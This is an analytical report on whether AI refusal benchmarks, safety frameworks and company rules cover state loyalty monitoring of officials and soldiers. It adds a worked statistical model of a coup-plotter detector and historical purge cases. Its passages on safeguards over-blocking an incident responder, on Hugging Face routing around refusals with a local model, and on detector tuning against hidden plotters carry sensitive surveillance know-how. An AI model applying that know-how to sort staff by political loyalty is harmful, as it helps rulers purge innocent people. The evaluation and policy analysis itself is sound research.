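Whether a chatbot will help an official judge a colleague's loyalty depends on the model's training and on the rules its maker sets for customers. Researchers test the training by sending models harmful requests and counting how many they refuse. Several of these tests now include requests an authoritarian government might make, but almost all their published surveillance examples involve watching citizens.

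### The Dictatorship Eval

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall reports testing five models in March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. He wrote 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian regimes. In each, a government or company wants help to gain undue control over others, for example by building a mass surveillance system, spreading disinformation or hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors.

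The requests come at six levels of difficulty, from the easiest, where the user openly states the harmful purpose, to the hardest, where the request looks routine and only the surrounding material reveals what it is for. Language models score each response out of 5, in rotation so that no model marks its own work. A score of 4 or 5 means the model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part. Hall had not yet checked the scores against human judgement when he published the results.

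Claude and GPT resisted every direct request and Gemini resisted most of them, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. The models generally resisted less as the requests became less explicit, and at the hardest level all five complied almost every time.

The people under surveillance in Hall's examples are protest organisers, political dissidents, company critics and citizens who receive a "Civic Responsibility Score". The example closest to a state's own staff is a request to design a court reform that would end judicial independence, which Grok fulfilled. That reform would work by changing the law and involves no monitoring of judges. Hall does not report how many of the 138 scenarios concern soldiers or officials, so his examples are only a rough guide to the whole set.

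The set-up also differs from how a security department would use a model. Hall gave the models no *system prompt*, the standing instructions an organisation writes when it deploys a model. A ministry could use these to tell the model that it is assisting an authorised leak-investigation team. A model that refuses an anonymous user might accept the same request from that team.

Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that by July 2026 the test had grown to nine levels and 103 scenarios withheld from the public, and had covered 20 models. Resistance ranged from 91.3% for Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 to zero for Llama 4 Maverick. The site is a weak source, and its account is inconsistent, since it also describes Llama as refusing every direct request. It also misreads the top score as meaning that Fable 5 refuses 91% of all requests, when the figure covers only requests designed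 to be authoritarian. A test would have to include legitimate requests to measure whether a model refuses those too.

### Surveillance in SocialHarmBench

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) is a larger set of 585 requests about political and social harm, 98 of which (16.8%) are about surveillance. It defines surveillance as AI systems that monitor "individuals or populations" for political control, oppression or social manipulation. An army that used AI to screen its officers for political loyalty would fit this definition, because officers are individuals and the aim is political control.

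The sample requests, however, all concern people who don't work for the state. One asks for fake online identities to infiltrate political groups, another asks which ethnic groups deserve closer surveillance, and a third asks for a system to monitor a regime's ethnic and political enemies. Pandey and colleagues also based some requests on historical events, including Stalin's purges, whose victims included many Red Army officers. Some requests may therefore involve soldiers, but the published statistics classify them by topic, period and place, not by whether the target works for the state.

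Few other tests cover surveillance in any depth, and loyalty monitoring is only one part of that topic. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) found no earlier benchmark that treats surveillance as a dedicated area of harm based on how real systems work. They name two widely used tests, HarmBench and AgentHarm, as examples that don't, and they consider SocialHarmBench the one that comes closest to doing so.

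SocialHarmBench provides some evidence about whether refusal rates carry over from one kind of political request to another. The table gives the percentage of requests each model fulfilled in three of the benchmark's seven categories, without any attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so only the pattern is useful.

| Model | Surveillance | Political manipulation | War crimes |
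|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 22% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 10% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 12% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 49% | 30% |

A model's compliance rate in one category is a poor guide to its rate in another. Seven of the eight models fulfilled more surveillance requests than requests in either of the other two categories, and GPT-4o's rate was more than ten times higher for surveillance than for war crimes. Claude had the lowest or joint lowest rate in all seven categories and Mistral the highest or joint highest, but the ranking between them changes considerably. Qwen tied with Mistral for the highest rate on surveillance, but on propaganda only Claude had a lower rate than Qwen.

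Some of this variation may come from how bluntly the researchers worded the requests in each category. Still, if refusal rates differ this much between topics in one benchmark, an evaluator can't assume that a model will refuse to spy on officers as often as it refuses to spy on protesters.

### Requests that could be innocent

Pandey and colleagues left out requests that could plausibly be innocent, such as general programming tasks involving encryption, so that almost any helpful response would count as harmful. This makes sense for scoring, since a refusal rate means little if testers can't agree which requests a model should refuse. But it also excludes many requests a loyalty monitor would make. For example, "Find the person in this unit who is leaking documents" might come from an honest investigator or from a ruler hunting for critics.

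Tests with a category for coups may also fail to cover loyalty monitoring clearly. The benchmark used in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) includes 12 requests under "Military Coup" and 12 under "Surveillance State". A ruler's request for a list of officers who might turn against him fits neither category neatly, and a model trained to treat coups as harmful may classify helping him as the safe response.

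It is unclear whether models would refuse such requests too rarely or too often. Hall found that models complied a little more when a request used euphemisms, which are common in personnel security, and this suggests they would refuse too rarely. There is also evidence that they would refuse too often. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to a statement quoted by Live in the Future, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". An investigator looking into a real insider could be blocked in the same way.

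A better test would use matched requests that differ only in the target, such as protest organisers or army officers, or only in the stated reason, such as leaked secrets or political opinions. Some versions would be clearly lawful, and refusing those would count as an error. *PowerBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to requests that would shift power, measuring whether a model's help depends on who is asking, in which language, and whom the request affects.

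### Anthropic's audit of its own models

Anthropic has added a measure based on Hall's work to its testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an automated audit with about 1,300 scenarios. Two other AI models each act out every scenario, playing the user and inventing the surroundings, and a judge model scores Opus 4.8's behaviour on several dozen measures.

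The relevant measure, "undermining liberal democracy", covers willing cooperation with actions that seriously threaten democracy, including planning a coup, planning an *autogolpe* (a seizure of extra power by a leader already in office), and "politically-motivated government surveillance". A footnote credits the Dictatorship Eval as the inspiration. Hall writes in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic is using his test to train its models as well as evaluate them, but the system card describes only the evaluation.

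Anthropic's definition depends on the motive and does not mention who is being watched. It suits loyalty monitoring better than a definition limited to citizens, because screening officers for their political views would count. But the model has to infer the motive, and a government would rarely describe its surveillance as political. Anthropic does not report how many of the scenarios involve surveillance, or whether any involve a state's own staff.

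The audit's format would suit this task well because the models that act out the scenarios can write a system prompt, provide imitation tools and continue a conversation over many turns. They could play a ministry's security office that begins with an ordinary leak inquiry and gradually asks for more about officers' opinions. Hall's original test, which had no system prompt, could not do this.

### Company rules and a disputed report

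A company can also use its terms to restrict what customers do with its models. In early 2026, Anthropic objected to the US government using its models for mass domestic surveillance. Hall recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

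Whether a ban on mass domestic surveillance covers a state's own forces depends on what "mass" means. If it refers to the number of people, reading the messages of everyone in a ministry may affect too few people to count. If it means watching people whether or not anyone suspects them, such a programme would count even in a unit of 200. The word "domestic" is also a problem because many soldiers serve abroad. A government could also argue that checking its own employees' work accounts is personnel security, not surveillance. A ban on any surveillance of a country's own nationals would cover soldiers more clearly, but read literally, it would also prohibit ordinary leak investigations.

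Other company rules focus on political harm. According to *PowerBench*, Anthropic prohibits helping with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI prohibits helping to erode civic participation. Anthropic's rule seems to fit a purge of officers better, since removing everyone who might refuse an illegal order concentrates power even if no citizen notices. OpenAI's would more naturally cover citizens who vote, protest or organise. It might still protect a civil servant who attends a weekend demonstration, but it is less clear that it would protect an officer who questions an order on duty.

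Hall recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order. That promise has little bearing on staff monitoring, because a government can often lawfully read messages on its own systems. Such monitoring could still make officials afraid to object.

A case from 2025 shows how these rules would work in practice. Reuters reported that AI was reading staff messages at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the agency denied the report. It is unclear what the software read, if anything, and what it was looking for. A leader depends on civil servants like the agency's staff as well as on soldiers.

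If the report was right, the ban on mass domestic surveillance might apply, because the software was reading the messages of employees whom nobody suspected. The agency could reply that these were work messages belonging to their employer. Whether the rule against concentrating power and Anthropic's measure of politically motivated surveillance applied would depend on what the software was searching for. The same software reading the same messages could be doing ordinary security work if it looked for leaked personal data, or loyalty monitoring if it looked for criticism of the country's leaders.

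The denial points to another problem with enforcement. To apply its rules, an AI company would need to know how the agency used its model, and it would depend mainly on the agency for that information. A contract that relies on the customer's own description of its purpose offers little protection if the agency and a journalist's sources disagree about basic facts. Access to usage logs would help, but a defence ministry would have good reasons not to share them.

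### What Anthropic's safety framework measures

All of these tests and rules concern willingness, not capability. AI companies decide which dangerous capabilities to measure in their safety frameworks.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour. It also ran separate tests of hacking ability. It did not assess the model's ability to carry out surveillance, whether of the public or of a state's own forces. One of the misalignment risks it considered was "undermining decisions within major governments", but this concerns a model that acts against its instructions, not an official who uses an obedient model against subordinates.

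The choice partly reflects the kinds of disaster that the policy addresses. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, for example, refers to events at least as harmful as Covid-19. A threshold based on deaths can't easily capture the harm from loyalty monitoring, which kills nobody directly and at worst would produce an army that no longer refuses unlawful orders.

Anthropic already has the means to measure such a capability. It has versions of its models without safeguards, and one of them, based on Opus 4.7, helped run the audit of Opus 4.8. It also reports hacking results with and without safeguards. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 when neither had safeguards, and about equal when both did. Anthropic could report surveillance results in the same way.

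Tests used to show compliance with European law may not cover loyalty monitoring either. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembles tests that could provide evidence under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. They include SocialHarmBench and questions about a model's approval of political leaders, its authoritarian attitudes and its views on human rights. A model could express unobjectionable views on all of these and still accurately rank officers by likely disloyalty. By contrast, one of the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons examines whether an answer makes the user more capable than general knowledge would. A similar test for surveillance would compare how well investigators identify staged insiders with and without the model's help.

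### Whether companies should restrict workplace monitoring

There is a good case for leaving workplace monitoring to the law. Courts, legislatures and staff unions can examine the facts of a particular employer, while a model has only the information the user gives it. Hall makes a similar argument about government requests in general. The same request might describe legitimate administration or the beginnings of repression, and a model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for most institutional work. Such refusals would also mean private companies were overruling elected governments. The argument is even stronger for staff monitoring, because agencies that hold secrets have a duty to find leakers, and good monitoring can also expose a coup plot.

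The law is weakest where loyalty monitoring is most dangerous. A ruler who wants to remove reluctant officers may control the legislature, appoint the judges or classify the programme. Soldiers generally have fewer workplace rights than civilians, and those under suspicion may never learn why they lost a promotion. The public also has less opportunity to object because the monitoring happens inside institutions that are meant to be secret. In such a state, an AI company's refusal might be one of the few limits that the ruler did not set.

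Refusals are a weak limit, though. Hugging Face got around them by analysing the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it ran on its own computers, and a ministry could get around refusals the same way. Hall accepts that the head of an AI company or a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails, and argues for rules outside the model to restrain such people.

These arguments support a narrow rule. Companies could allow monitoring of conduct, such as copying secret files, but prohibit the use of their models to sort a state's staff by political opinion or likely response to an unlawful order. The rule would cover the Environmental Protection Agency case if the software was searching for criticism, and would still allow ordinary leak investigations. Because customers can disguise their purpose, enforcement would have to rely mainly on contracts and independent review of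 how the models are used. The rule would also bind only the companies that adopted it, so evaluators would still need to measure how well unrestricted models can do this sorting.

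## One detector applied to both groups: a worked comparison

The CERT and Hacker News results come from different software as well as different groups of people, so this section applies the same hypothetical detector to the general public and to military officers. Suppose the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. That is far better than the hypothetical polygraph of 2003, which also caught 80% of spies but wrongly failed 16% of innocent people. A ruler runs the detector on 50 million adults, of whom 50,000 organise protests, and on 20,000 officers, of whom ten are plotting a coup. The figures for the detector and the two groups are all assumptions. "Innocent" here means only that a person is not one of those the ruler is looking for, since organising a protest may be legal.

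### Two lists of names

| | Public | Security forces |
|---|---|---|
| People watched | 50,000,000 | 20,000 |
| People sought | 50,000 organisers | 10 plotters |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| People sought whom the detector flags | 40,000 | 8 |
| Innocent people whom the detector flags | 499,500 | about 200 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 3.8% |

The detector is less precise for the security forces than for citizens. It flags about 25 loyal officers for every plotter it finds, compared with about 12 innocent citizens for every organiser.

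The length of each list matters more than its precision. If an investigator needs a week to look into one person, 20 investigators can work through the 208 officers in about ten weeks. If they confirm 80% of the plotters and clear 99% of the loyal officers, they will be left with six plotters and two innocent people. Plotters would then make up about 75% of the remaining names, compared with 3.8% of the original list. The public list has 539,500 names, about 22 times as many as Xinjiang's platform flagged in its best-documented week, and would keep more than 10,000 investigators busy for a year. A state without that many investigators has to ignore most of the list or punish people without checking.

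Precision is lower in the forces only because plotters are half as common there as organisers are among the public. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on decisions in which some errors cost more than others, proves a formula for converting a detector's probabilities from one base rate to another. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

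new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

A precision of 7.4% corresponds to odds of 0.080. The base-rate odds in the forces are half those in the public, so the precision odds also halve, to 0.040, which gives a precision of 3.8%. An evaluator could therefore work out precision in an army from a test on the public, without testing any soldiers. But Elkan assumes that only the base rate changes, which here means that plotters look as suspicious to the detector as organisers do, and loyal officers look as harmless as ordinary citizens. That assumption fails if plotters are trained to hide.

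### The price of a mistake

Whether a ruler gains by acting on a flag depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C_false be the cost of acting against an innocent person, C_miss the cost of leaving a guilty one alone, and p the probability that this person is guilty. Then

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of not flagging = p × C_miss

Flagging has the lower expected loss when p exceeds C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss). This is Elkan's rule with the loss from a correct decision set to zero. It can justify acting against someone who is probably innocent, as in his example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

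If missing a plotter is 1,000 times as bad for the ruler as a false alarm, the threshold for removal is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Each officer on the list has a 3.8% chance of being a plotter, so the ruler removes all 208. But if loyal officers are hard to replace, missing a plotter might be only 20 times as bad. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%, and the ruler should remove no one on the list. The break-even ratio is 25, the number of loyal officers flagged for each plotter.

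The total bill, measured in false alarms, gives the same answer:

| Cost of a missed plotter | Remove nobody | Remove the 208 | Remove all 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 240 | 19,990 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,200 | 19,990 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 20,200 | 19,990 |

In the last row, dismissing every officer gives the lowest total loss, which is absurd because a ruler with no army has lost what he was protecting. The formula gives this result because it counts the first wrongly removed officer as the same loss as the last. It is sound for small lists but becomes misleading as the list approaches the size of the force.

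The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows a flag. If a flag leads to a discreet check of records, a false alarm wastes a week of an investigator's time, and a low threshold makes sense. If it leads to dismissal or arrest, a false alarm does far more harm. A careful operator would use a low threshold for investigating and a high one for punishing, so an evaluator who reports a detector's results at a single threshold describes only one of its uses.

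Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that base rates and costs affect the best setting of a detector only through one ratio, which in this example is

(people sought × C_miss) ÷ (innocent people × C_false)

The same setting therefore suits both groups if missing a plotter does twice as much harm as missing an organiser and false alarms do equal harm in both groups. If wrongly removing an officer does ten times as much harm as wrongly detaining a citizen, missing a plotter has to do 20 times as much harm as missing an organiser. The greater harm of misses in the forces justifies flagging officers more readily than citizens only if it exceeds this threshold.

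The example also assumes that a plot exists. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about four or five coups or attempts a year since 2010. Spread evenly over some 190 countries, that is one attempt per country roughly every 40 years. A ruler who scanned his officers every year for 40 years and faced one plot would flag eight plotters and about 8,000 loyal officers, a precision of 0.1%. Even at a cost ratio of 1,000, the flags would be only just worth acting on. But coups are not evenly spread, and the count omits plots that collapse before anyone acts, so precision would be higher for a ruler with good reason to fear his army.

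### What purges have cost

History gives some idea of C_false, although nobody has put a single figure on it. *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) compiles biographies of the roughly 1,860 Soviet officers who held general-grade ranks before Stalin's purge of 1937–38. The state arrested more than half of them and executed at least 780. Officers who were young for their rank, and so probably more able, ran a higher risk. After the German invasion in 1941, the army promoted younger officers faster, which suggests it needed the kind of people the purge had removed. Zakharov and Sonin describe this evidence as correlational.

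They also argue that Stalin was not reacting to a real conspiracy. If they are right, there were almost no plotters and almost every arrest was a false alarm. Some of the damage was reversible. Of at least 117 officers arrested and later released without conviction, at least 95 returned to service.

A purge can also provoke the coup it was supposed to prevent, as Zakharov and Sonin say happened in Uganda in 1971 and Pakistan in 1999. *Institutions as Signals*, a paper on how dictators consolidate power in a crisis, describes a slower danger, in which a leader who can't tell who is plotting removes loyalists and becomes more exposed to the real plotters. Each false alarm then makes a missed plotter more dangerous. A false alarm is least likely to provoke a coup when the elite's ability to stage one is temporarily low, and Sudduth's *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* finds that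 dictators are more likely to remove rivals at those times.

Turkey has used a system close to the invented example. After the failed coup of July 2016, which the government blamed on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, the navy began using an Excel-based scoring system called the FETÖ-Meter to look for his secret supporters among officers. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) cites a state news agency's figure of at least 810,000 people profiled. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2018) credited the system with identifying 4,500 suspects in the navy.

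By April 2021 the defence ministry had dismissed 21,650 officers. According to official statements, 8,651 soldiers took part in the coup attempt, so at most 40% of those dismissed can have taken part, and probably fewer, since the participants included private soldiers and cadets. The state was also looking for sympathisers and published no test of whether it had found them, so this figure does not measure precision. Turkut and Yıldız found that the dismissals were indiscriminate, but they relied mainly on interviews with ten former members of the armed forces, who had personal reasons to see them that way.

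Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who designed the system, said he had started work on it seven or eight years before the coup attempt. The unit that ran it opened two months after the attempt, and nobody can say whether the system would have found the plotters in time.

### Ten chances to be caught

A recall of 80% does not determine how often the detector misses all ten plotters.

| How the plotters escape | Recall for each plotter | Chance that all ten escape |
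|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 80% | 0.2^10, about 1 in 10 million |
| Independently, with concealment that lowers recall | 30% | 0.7^10, or 2.8% |
| All by the same method, which works one time in five | 80% | 20% |

The first and last rows have the same recall, but the chance that the whole plot goes unnoticed is about two million times higher in the last. Misses are independent when each has its own cause, such as one officer's quiet habits or a gap in another's records. They are correlated when the plotters use the same trick or the detector has the same blind spot for all of them. Officers who trust each other and share the same training are likely to make the same choices, so the last row is probably closer to a real plot than the first. Protest organisers copy each other too, but 50,000 of them in different towns are less likely to depend on a single method.

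Smaller plots are also harder to detect. If a detector has a recall of 30% and its misses are independent, it will miss all three members of a three-person plot 34% of the time.

Counting only total escapes overstates the detector's effectiveness, because it assumes that catching one member stops the plot. If the other nine can carry on, the risk depends on who is left. When a plot depends on one particular commander, the ruler's risk is the chance of missing that commander, which is 20% at a recall of 80%, regardless of how many other members the detector finds.

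### How many people a coup needs

The case for a high C_miss in the forces rests on the idea that coups need few people and revolutions need many. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) makes the strongest version of the claim about coups. In its model, a coup's strength comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and "numbers have zero marginal product", so adding people of no particular importance contributes nothing. This is a feature of the model, not an empirical finding.

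Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* describes a different mechanism. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh argues that a coup's success depends on communication and coordination among the security forces, because soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will win and very dangerous to pick the wrong side. A small group could then win by convincing everyone else that it has already won.

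Evidence on the size of coups depends on how researchers define a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011) compared these definitions and listed one that counts only coups by "small military coalitions". Researchers cannot use data collected under that definition to test whether coups are small. Powell and Thyne's own definition covers coups by any members of the elite within the state apparatus.

Turkey's coup attempt shows the difference between planning a coup and carrying one out. Its 8,651 participants were only 1.5% of the armed forces but far more than ten people, and the attempt still failed. They included 1,676 private soldiers and 1,224 cadets, many of whom may have learned of the plan that night. A detector that looks for signs of plotting could have found only the people who knew beforehand.

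The best-known number for protest is the "3.5% rule" of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which holds that governments have rarely survived when at least 3.5% of the population joined a nonviolent movement at its peak. In the invented country, that would be 1.75 million adults. The encyclopedia article *3.5% rule* reports an objection by Alexei Anisin, who says that the underlying data leave out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions. If failures are missing, the data overstate the chance of success at 3.5%, and a real movement may need more people. Chenoweth and a colleague have since extended and corrected the data. The dispute hardly matters for the comparison with coups, since no plausible correction would reduce 1.75 million to a few thousand.

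Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, build a threshold of this kind into a model of Stalin's mass terror. A revolt fails if the share of the population taking part is below a critical value θ. A dictator who knows that his enemies are fewer than this has no reason to repress anyone, so a missed enemy costs him nothing. Once the share of enemies, α, exceeds θ, he has to remove enough people to bring it back down. His police label each person correctly with probability ρ, so the share of real enemies among those labelled is

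q = ρα ÷ (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

and the share of the population he removes is

m = (α − θ) ÷ (q − θ)

Suppose θ is 3.5%, 5% of adults are enemies, and the police are right 90% of the time. Then q is 32% and m is 5.2%. The dictator removes 2.6 million people, about 1.8 million of them innocent, to get rid of about 840,000 enemies. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a dictator with poor information would do this knowingly.

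Suppose that losing power is equally bad for the ruler however it happens, and that missing all ten plotters is as dangerous as missing all 50,000 organisers. As a rough estimate, a missed plotter is then on average 5,000 times as harmful to the ruler as a missed organiser, far above the threshold of two or even 20. This supports the claim that misses matter more in the forces, but only on average.

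### Where the claim breaks down

Ranking detectors by average recall can pick the wrong one when a single arrest exposes a whole plot. If any captured plotter would name the rest, the ruler loses only when the detector misses all ten. A detector with 30% recall and independent misses lets the whole plot escape 2.8% of the time, while one with 80% recall and a shared blind spot does so 20% of the time, so the first protects him better.

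When plotters share one method of hiding, its failure can also expose them all at once. If a detector has 80% recall and its misses are independent, it catches all ten plotters only 11% of the time. If they all depend on one method that fails four times in five, it catches all ten 80% of the time. Turkey treated the use of a single messaging app as this kind of link. Statewatch (2024) describes prosecutions based on alleged use of ByLock, an encrypted app similar to Signal, and argues that the trials were unfair. An app can link the members of a plot, but it also links them to everyone else who installed it.

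Confessions have the same weakness. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, one of the Red Army's top commanders, confessed under torture to being a German agent. With the invented detector, investigators would question 25 loyal officers for each plotter, and if they pressed hard enough, some of the 25 would name other innocent people. One finding might then lead investigators to believe in a plot that did not exist.

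Large plots may leak without any detector. Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?* reports an estimate by a researcher named Grimes that secrets leak sooner when more people share them. He based it on three secrets that came out, one after nearly 25 years and the others after about six. His estimate is weak evidence about a plot that has to stay secret for a few weeks, and his sample could not include secrets that never leaked.

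A ruler can also reduce C_miss, the expected harm from a missed plot. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, finds that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed, and suggests that a presidential guard set up in advance makes capture less likely. An undetected plot already fails about half the time, if the 1970s success rate is a guide. A good guard lowers C_miss further and gives the ruler less reason to purge on thin evidence, but he then depends on the guard's loyalty.

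The threats from the two groups also overlap. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* argues that civilian support is a common part of coups, citing recent ones in Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea. If plotters wait for crowds before they move, a missed organiser in the capital could be as dangerous to a ruler as a missed colonel.

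## Which measures transfer and which must be built separately

The worked comparison used the same recall and false-positive rate for the detector among officers as among the public. No published study seems to have tested one system on both groups, so the evidence on whether those rates would match comes from the five cases and from research on how well other AI test scores carry over.

### The five cases side by side

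| Case | People tested | Source of the right answers | What it measures | What it lacks for loyalty monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking anonymous accounts | Hacker News and Reddit users | Links the users had published, or one account split in two | Recall and precision | Colleagues who resemble each other, people who hide |
| Xinjiang police platform | A region's whole population | None | Numbers flagged and detained | Any error rate |
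| Insider-threat benchmarks | Mostly invented employees | The simulator's answer key | Recall, precision and false alarms | Plots by several people |
| Pentagon polygraph programme | Staff, applicants and volunteers | Certain only in laboratory studies | Accuracy on volunteers | Trained adversaries in real interviews |
| Refusal tests and company rules | Nobody, since the subject is the model | The testers' view of what a model should refuse | Willingness | Capability |

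Only three of the five cases produce a score that could transfer. The Xinjiang records contain no correct answers to score against, and the refusal tests measure only willingness. The other three cases used different software for different tasks, so a gap between their scores could come from the software, the task or the people.

### What happens to scores when a test changes

Researchers have studied transfer more directly on ordinary AI benchmarks. The mildest change is to reword the questions. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models scored lower on reworded questions, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

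Larger changes also alter how models rank. When researchers changed a benchmark's mix of subjects, 53.3% of the English comparisons in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) showed a significant shift in a model's ranks. This result is relevant to monitoring soldiers because an army's messages cover a different mix of subjects from Reddit's. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines a larger change, from tests of common sense to practical tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places between the two, and the best three on one were seldom the best three on the other. The paper is a weak guide to current systems because its models include some small ones from 2022 and 2023.

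*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on public tests and again on hidden ones. A *rank correlation* is 1 when two tests put systems in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. On the planning task, the correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams, although scores fell by 11.3 points on average. On the execution task, it was −0.13 among 13 teams, with a confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with anything from moderate agreement to a strong reversal. Patel and colleagues argue against relying on leaderboards but accept that the evidence is too thin to confirm this.

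None of these studies switched to a different group of people or gave the people observed a reason to deceive. Medicine offers a closer comparison. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) notes that diagnostic tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations. Developers start with expert technicians and clear-cut cases, the equivalent of caught spies in loyalty monitoring, while doctors see early, mild and complicated cases.

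This evidence suggests a rough rule: scores transfer less reliably than rankings, and rankings fail to transfer when the task itself changes. The table applies this rule to ten measures.

| Measure | What probably transfers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of processing text | Score | Good |
| Accuracy of reading and summarising documents | Ranking | Fair |
| Joining records about one person | Score, as a minimum | Fair |
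| Inferring attitudes from text | Perhaps the ranking | Weak |
| Attributing unsigned writing | Perhaps the ranking | Weak |
| Recall against trained adversaries | Not the score, and perhaps not the ranking | Weak |
| Detecting a group | Neither | None |
| Time to detection | Neither | None |
| Calibration at very low base rates | Neither | Weak |
| Gain from personnel files | Neither | None |

"None" means that the existing tests do not measure the thing at all, so there is no public score to carry over.

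### Reading, joining and summarising

The cost per page should carry over almost exactly from mass surveillance to loyalty monitoring, because a page costs the same to process whoever wrote it. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per online profile. If reading one officer's records cost the same, one pass over 20,000 officers would cost $20,000 to $80,000. Personnel files could be much longer than online profiles, but few states would find even the higher cost an obstacle.

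The ranking of models by accuracy probably carries over to military messages. These messages are full of abbreviations and local references, which should lower every model's score, but the rewording study suggests that the more accurate models would stay ahead.

A model's score for joining records in a public test should be a minimum for loyalty monitoring, because an employer's staff numbers already link many of the records that police have to link by matching faces and phones. The software around the model also affects the result. In OrgForge-IT, Flynt's simulated company, one employee's phone call and the suspicious login that followed it were stored under two different names. The pipeline gave the investigating model both records, and all ten models connected them. A fair test therefore has to score the whole system, since a model on its own might never see the second record.

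The ability to summarise evidence across documents also looks robust, but the scoring can hide it. All ten models pieced together a three-day file theft. When Flynt rewrote the instructions in looser language, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 still reached the right verdicts but lost credit for the theft, because they described it in their own words and the scoring program accepted only fixed labels. An evaluator who used different scoring rules for the public and for officers could mistake a difference in scoring for a failure to transfer.

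### Attitudes and unsigned writing

It is harder to judge how well a system reads a person's attitude, because the person's true attitude is often unknown. Research on lie detection offers a partial substitute. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a model that classifies recordings of people as truthful or deceptive. Its developers trained it on two collections of recordings and tested it on a third. In one such test, which they call challenging, it was right 56.42% of the time, little better than a coin toss if lies and truths were about equally common. People are right only about 54% of the time, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025).

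The model still beat older specialised detectors in most of the transfers, which is some evidence that a ranking of detectors can hold for new people even when scores fall sharply. But lying and disaffection are different, and a detector of one may be useless for the other.

For unsigned writing, scores don't carry over from one public test to another. At 90% precision and with about 10,000 candidates, the system built by Lermen and colleagues identified 63.2% of people when it matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, but only 8.5% when it matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, using profiles that contained only film reviews. A unit's paperwork might be as uninformative as the reviews or much richer than the LinkedIn profiles, so neither figure predicts the result there. The ranking of systems is more likely to carry over, but the evidence for that compares only two versions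 of one system.

### Measures that need their own tests

*Recall against trained adversaries.* The National Research Council's committee collected 52 sets of laboratory polygraph results from people with no training in beating the test, with a median of 48 people in each. At thresholds that wrongly failed about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%. The committee thought the range too wide for chance alone and had little success in explaining it. Because recall varies this much even without training, an evaluator can't estimate recall against trained people by subtracting a standard amount from recall on untrained people. Training might also change which system ranks higher, if one relies on clues that are easy to hide and another on clues that aren't.

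The insider-threat benchmarks don't test whether a detector can recognise a plot from the contacts between its members. A test of this would also have to count how often the detector mistakes a group of friends for a plot.

Account-linking tests can't measure time to detection, because a match between an account and a name has no start date. OrgForge-IT gives each insider a first day of misconduct, but uses the date only to check whether models raise the alarm too early. Its leaderboard doesn't report how many days late they were. Its weekly reading and two-sign rule can also add delay, since a theft whose steps fall in different weeks could pass unnoticed at first.

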